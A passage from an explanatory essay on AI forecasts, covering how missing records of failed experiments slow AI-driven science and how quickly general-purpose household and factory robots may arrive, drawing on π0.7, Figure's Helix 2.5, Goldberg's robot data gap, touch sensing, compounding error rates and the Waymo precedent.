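Human scientists read the same one-sided literature, but they also remember their own failures and hear about other people's in conversation. An experienced chemist may know that a reagent behaves differently depending on the supplier, or that several groups have quietly given up on a family of materials. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI lacks this knowledge, and that training on more published papers can't supply it.

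The gap therefore limits AI more than it limits experienced specialists, at least in their own field. But chemists remember only some of their experiments, and that knowledge is lost when they retire. At Haverford, the model that outperformed the chemists was trained on a written record of their own decade of work on these materials. If many laboratories shared their notebooks, an AI could learn from all of them, which no person could do.

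An AI also has to change its plans when an experiment fails. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs in response to contrary results in only 26% of cases. Bisht and colleagues blame this partly on training data that leaves out the ideas researchers abandoned on the way to a successful paper. If they are right, records of whole investigations, including the failed attempts, would be more useful than long lists of failed reactions.

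AI may not need other people's records of failed experiments. Fedus notes that coding agents improved by trying things, seeing what failed and adjusting. An AI with a laboratory could practise in the same way, though far more slowly.

### How much delay the gap causes

Neither Wesney nor Bisht and colleagues estimate how many years the lack of data on failed experiments adds to Wesney's range for science. That depends on how many attempts fail for each success and on how scarce successes are. Bisht and colleagues call the amount of data needed an open research question.

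For a narrow problem with fast experiments, the delay from missing data is probably months at most. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues found that a few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially and could be more informative than 100,000 similar ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the GPT-5 protein project produced about 150,000 data points in six months. An AI would still need new experiments for a different problem.

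In medicine, an AI can't quickly recreate decades of failed drug trials, and Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test is only partly informative. Most of this delay comes from slow experiments, so a forecast that adds separate time for slow experiments and for missing records of failures may count some years twice. Part of the constraint depends on drug companies' permission, because they could shorten the delay by releasing the records they already have.

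## General-purpose robots in homes and factories

Data is a bigger problem for robot developers than for chemists, who at least publish the experiments that work. Hardly anyone has recorded the movements and forces needed to fold a shirt or fit a part to a car. Wesney gives physical robotics later dates than any other single domain, 2033–2045, and cites scarce data and unreliable hardware among his reasons. By late 2026 robots had tidied unfamiliar living rooms and worked for months in a car factory, which provides some evidence on both problems.

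### What each forecast would count as success

Forecasts for robots differ partly because they cover different kinds of robots. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the start-up Physical Intelligence, gave his forecast to Patel in September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. The same month, Rodney Brooks, who has been building humanoid robots since 1992, gave a much later date for them in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, lists the older dates he still stands by. Cotra and Lee gave their forecasts in Asterisk.

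| Forecaster | What would count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | A robot that runs a household by itself | Median of 2030 |
| Brooks | The first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | After 2035 |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 |
| Brooks | An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 or later |
| Cotra | AI that could sustain itself and grow without people | More likely than not within 10 years |
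| Lee | The same | Median of 50 years |

Levine describes a robot that takes a few general instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and then runs the house for six months or a year. He first said this was less than ten years away and settled on five when Patel pressed him, so 2030 is a loose estimate. He wouldn't guess what share of all physical work robots could do by then.

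Levine and Brooks could both be right, because a machine on wheels with two simple grippers might run a house without being humanoid or having dexterous hands. Brooks expects plenty of robots within 15 years, many with wheels instead of feet and grippers instead of hands, and predicts that people will still call them humanoids. The two do disagree, though, about how soon any robot could cope with a cluttered home. In mid-2026 Brooks thought even his own dates for this might be too early, because nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory.

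Company leaders tend to give earlier dates. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* puts worldwide installations of industrial robots of all kinds at just over 600,000 in 2025.

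Cotra and Lee are forecasting self-sufficient AI, which is much harder to achieve than robots that do housework. If everyone died, the AI would have to keep its power stations running, mine quartz and turn it into chips. Lee thinks that once someone has built a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands of humanoids, and she thinks they mainly lack intelligence. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly.

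One way to test her view is to let an expert control the robot remotely. If the expert can do the chore, the robot's body is good enough and only the software is missing.

### How a robot foundation model learns

Levine's company builds robot foundation models. Each is a single model, trained on data from many tasks or robots, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's April 2026 model. The company started with an ordinary AI model that could already interpret pictures and text, so it could recognize a fridge before it was trained to open one. The company then added a smaller network that produces the movements.

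Much of the robot data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. A computer records the camera images and the position of every joint, and the model learns to predict what the person did next. On most of the company's robots, π0.7 predicts one second of movement at a time. The robot carries out the first third to half of that movement, then the model makes a new prediction from new camera images.

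A robot that only copies people can't do much better than they did, and people are slow and clumsy when they operate robots by remote control. The robot therefore also has to practise the task by itself, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence introduced this method in November 2025 to make its robots faster and more reliable.

Practice also produces a lot of failures. π0.7 can learn from them because each recording is labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and then on all of them. Without the labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make the robot perform worse, but with them it kept improving.

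People can also teach π0.7 with words. Its training data included no robot recordings of loading an air fryer, and it failed when asked to cook a sweet potato without further guidance. It could do the job when someone talked it through each step, so the team used those instructions to train a second model to do the coaching. With that model instructing it, the robot did about as well as with a human coach. The task wasn't completely new, since similar appliances appear in the videos of people and the outside data that π0.7 learned from. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new.

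### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar robots

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has seen in training. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, it followed series of three to six instructions much more reliably than the company's earlier models. It also folds more laundry and builds more boxes per hour than earlier models that specialised in those jobs. Ai and colleagues didn't compare its speed on these jobs with that of a person working by hand.

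Ten expert teleoperators tried to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, which none of them had used for this before, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7, which had no recordings of these arms folding anything, succeeded 80% of the time. It therefore matched people controlling an awkward machine, but people folding shirts by hand would hardly ever fail.

The result is also weak evidence against Cotra's view that robots mostly lack intelligence. The experts knew how to fold a shirt, so the arms or the controls must have held them back. But it was their first attempt, and they would probably have improved with practice.

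Market Business News reports that robots from the humanoid maker Figure, running its Helix 2.5 model, completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to results published in September 2026. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots had trained on these tasks, but in other places.

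Helix 2.5's success rate on these three chores is far above the 12% that Stanford's 2026 index reported for household robots, but the tests used different tasks, so the difference doesn't show how fast robots are improving. Helix 2.5 also weakens Brooks's complaint that nobody had shown a robot coping with real homes, although the chores don't require climbing stairs or opening unfamiliar doors.

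### The 100,000-year data gap

*Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much data robots lack. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, starts from the text and images used to train a large AI model, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. A rough calculation for the text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens (word fragments) is about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break.

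Robots need video paired with the matching motor commands, and the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. Many robots working in parallel had collected it in under a year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT.

His calculation assumes that nobody ever collects data any faster. The time needed depends heavily on how many robots are working:

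| Data collection | Time to reach 100,000 robot-years |
|---|---|
| One robot-year every year | 100,000 years |
| One robot-year in the first year, then doubling annually | 17 years |
| One robot-year in the first year, then tripling annually | 11 years |
| 10,000 robots, eight hours a day | 30 years |
| 100,000 robots, day and night | 1 year |
| The world's five million industrial robots, day and night | About a week |

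As the last row suggests, lack of variety in the data is a bigger problem than the number of hours. Industrial robots could produce 100,000 years of data almost immediately, but most of it would show them welding the same joints. Goldberg notes that factories save little of it for this reason. Ai and colleagues found direct evidence that variety matters. When they removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 became much worse at new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less harm.

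The 100,000 years may also be more than robots need, because a model like π0.7 has already learned a great deal from text and pictures. But nobody knows how many words of text teach a robot as much as a minute of arm movement, so the true requirement could be larger or smaller.

Videos of people are a promising substitute for robot data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg argues that software can't recover the exact positions of fingers and objects from it, and he doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. Figure's results a year later are evidence against him. The company compared Helix 2.5 with a model trained the same way but without Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of the trials, while the model without Index completed 9%.

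Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. The results in the article came one month into the plan. At $20 per hour of film, the money would buy 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years, of video. That is much less than 100,000 years, but it should be far more varied than recordings from a few laboratories. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models become able to learn robot tasks from human video as they scale up.

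Robots have learned to walk, dance and do backflips in simulation, but simulation works much worse for teaching them to use their hands. Picking up a glass depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where the robot's fingers touch the surface. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. No simulator models these contacts accurately enough. This is one reason a robot's dancing is poor evidence of what robots can do with their hands. Another is that a dancing robot can repeat a fixed routine in an empty space, while a robot that clears a table has to deal with whatever is on it.

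Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs now, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and to save the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Other roboticists think general models will soon make most of this engineering unnecessary. The Robot Report describes a companion paper in which leading researchers from both sides set out the dispute.

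Levine agrees with Goldberg that robots will learn most from real work, but he wants to start from a general model. In September 2025 he hoped to have a robot doing something useful for real customers within one or two years. By February 2026 robots running models from his company, Physical Intelligence, were packing orders for one customer. In October the company opened its latest models to other companies, which can upload recordings from their own robots to adapt a model to those robots, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

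### The missing sense of touch

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, so more of it won't make robots dexterous. A video of someone's hands doesn't record what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

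Teleoperation doesn't solve this problem, because the person controlling the robot usually feels little or nothing of what it touches. Brooks also points out that AI learned from speech and pictures only after engineers had found good ways to record and transmit them. Nobody has done the same for touch, so there are no large archives of touch data.

The match demonstration shows how much touch helps someone who has always relied on it, but a machine might learn to work without it. One reader told Brooks about a woman who was born with no sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. Cameras also could not help a robot feel for one object among several in the pocket of a bag.

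The results from π0.7 are better evidence against Brooks. The model receives only camera images and joint positions, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers, yet it can peel vegetables, fold boxes and make espresso. Brooks's essay also mentions a "humanoid robot Olympics" proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, with 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult tasks in its own "Robot Olympics".

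Cameras are probably enough for a lot of housework, where the robot can see what it is holding and an error of a centimetre seldom matters. They are less likely to be enough for work inside walls and machines. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to fold laundry years before it could wire a house, which is consistent with touch being hard to replace.

Touch data may not stay scarce either. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has built a glove with a robot hand attached beside the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's movements, and its sensors record what it touches.

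### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates add up over the steps of a chore, as they do over a batch of invoices. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chore succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Levine's household robot has to work for at least six months, which at ten chores a day means about 1,800 chores:

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step chore | Failed chores in six months |
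|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 820 |
| 99% | 82% | 330 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 36 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 4 |

If Figure's chores had 20 steps each, a 56% success rate would mean the robot got about 97% of steps right. The model without Index would have got about 89% right. The sixfold improvement in finished chores would then come from a fourfold reduction in mistakes, from 11% of steps to 3%.

To raise its 56% to 98%, Figure would have to cut its robots' mistakes almost 30-fold, or nearly five halvings. Doing so by September 2030, when Levine's five years end, would mean halving them about every ten months. Even then, the owner would find a failed chore every five days. Many of these failures would be harmless, such as a badly folded towel, but some might be dangerous, such as a mishandled hot pan.

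The formula gives too low a success rate for robots that can correct themselves. A robot that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. Levine expects household robots to benefit from this, because a robot can usually see that it has folded a shirt badly and try again, although it can't undo a mistake like breaking a glass.

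### Hours at work and help from people

Figure 02, one of Figure's older humanoid robots, worked in BMW's South Carolina factory for ten months in 2025. According to Market Business News, it placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours and helped to build over 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds and three per car. BMW had to install extra safety barriers and improve the factory's mobile network.

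The speed is respectable, but such totals don't show how often someone had to step in. If the robot had placed 99% of the parts correctly, a person would have had to fix a mistake every 83 minutes. At 99.9%, that would have been every 14 hours, or less than once a shift.

Ambi's sorting machines are a successful product that still needs this kind of help. Goldberg says they drop a package a few times an hour, and people then fix the problem. His figures imply that each machine handles about 520 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%. That is good enough for a warehouse, where one person can look after several machines, but a robot in a private home may have nobody nearby to help.

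Makers of home robots plan to have people help the robots remotely. The company 1X is taking orders for its NEO humanoid at $20,000, or $499 a month, and said its first US deliveries would start in 2026. NEO has only basic autonomy, but owners can book an expert to supervise it remotely during harder tasks. If the expert costs $20 an hour, 25 hours of help would come to $500, about the same as the monthly fee. Remote supervision also lets a stranger see inside the home.

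Remote help is common in businesses too. The customer that packs orders with Levine's models told Physical Intelligence that each new version was faster and more reliable, which meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". These deployments are good evidence that robots can do paid work, but not that they can replace everyone who did it. Lee expects most automation to stay like this for a long time, with specialised machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

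Whether a robot is cheaper than a person depends on how long it lasts as well as how well it works. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, an upper-body robot from his former company, had worked for 35,236 hours when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. If a $20,000 robot lasted that long, each hour of work would cost 57 cents before repairs and electricity. If it wore out after 1,250 hours, the length of the BMW trial, each hour would cost $16, and a person might be cheaper in many countries.

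Legs make a robot more dangerous as well as more complicated. Humanoids balance by driving their legs with powerful motors, and if one falls, a metal leg can hit someone hard. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so full-sized humanoids can be dangerous even if small ones seem safe in videos. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a walking full-sized humanoid. Keeping that distance would be difficult in most kitchens and impossible when a robot is helping an old person out of bed. Robots on wheels avoid much of this danger but can't climb stairs.

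### Driverless taxis as a precedent

Driverless taxis are the best precedent for how long a robot takes to get from a demonstration to wide use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's self-driving cars on a Californian highway. By August 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. That was 39 years after the talk and 14 years after his ride.

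Waymo is still expanding slowly. It served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but in May it stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, as Brooks notes. It also depends on remote staff, who advise the cars in unclear situations, and on gig workers, who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

This support failed during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. There weren't enough staff to answer, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Home robots that rely on remote experts could get stuck in the same way if thousands of them needed help at once.

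Levine gave Patel several reasons why household robots should spread faster than self-driving cars have. When Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, software was bad at recognising objects in unfamiliar places, while today's robots start with much better vision. They can also draw on language models for common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. And a robot learning to handle dishes can make mistakes that nobody would allow from a car on the road, so companies can deploy home robots earlier and learn from the results.

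These are good reasons to expect a quicker start, but Waymo had an advantage over makers of home robots because it could buy cars that already ran reliably for years and that mechanics knew how to repair. Humanoid makers have to develop the body and the software at the same time.

Reliability may also improve slowly once the robots are in use. Lee told Asterisk that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take. Getting from 99% to 99.99% means cutting failures a hundredfold, or halving them 6.6 times. That would take 11 years at the rate METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving, which was 20 months per doubling.

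At the same pace, Figure's robots would need about eight years to get from 56% to 98% success on chores like those in its test, which points to late 2034. To meet Levine's date of 2030, they would have to improve twice as fast. That is possible, since robot models are getting better training data and AI research is speeding up. But a robot that succeeds 98% of the time on three chores still can't run a house, so the mid-2030s seem more likely than 2030 for the robot Levine described.

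Millions of such robots would come later still, because faster AI research can shorten software development much more than hardware testing. Proving that a motor lasts 20,000 hours takes more than two years of continuous running, unless engineers find a reliable way to wear it out faster.
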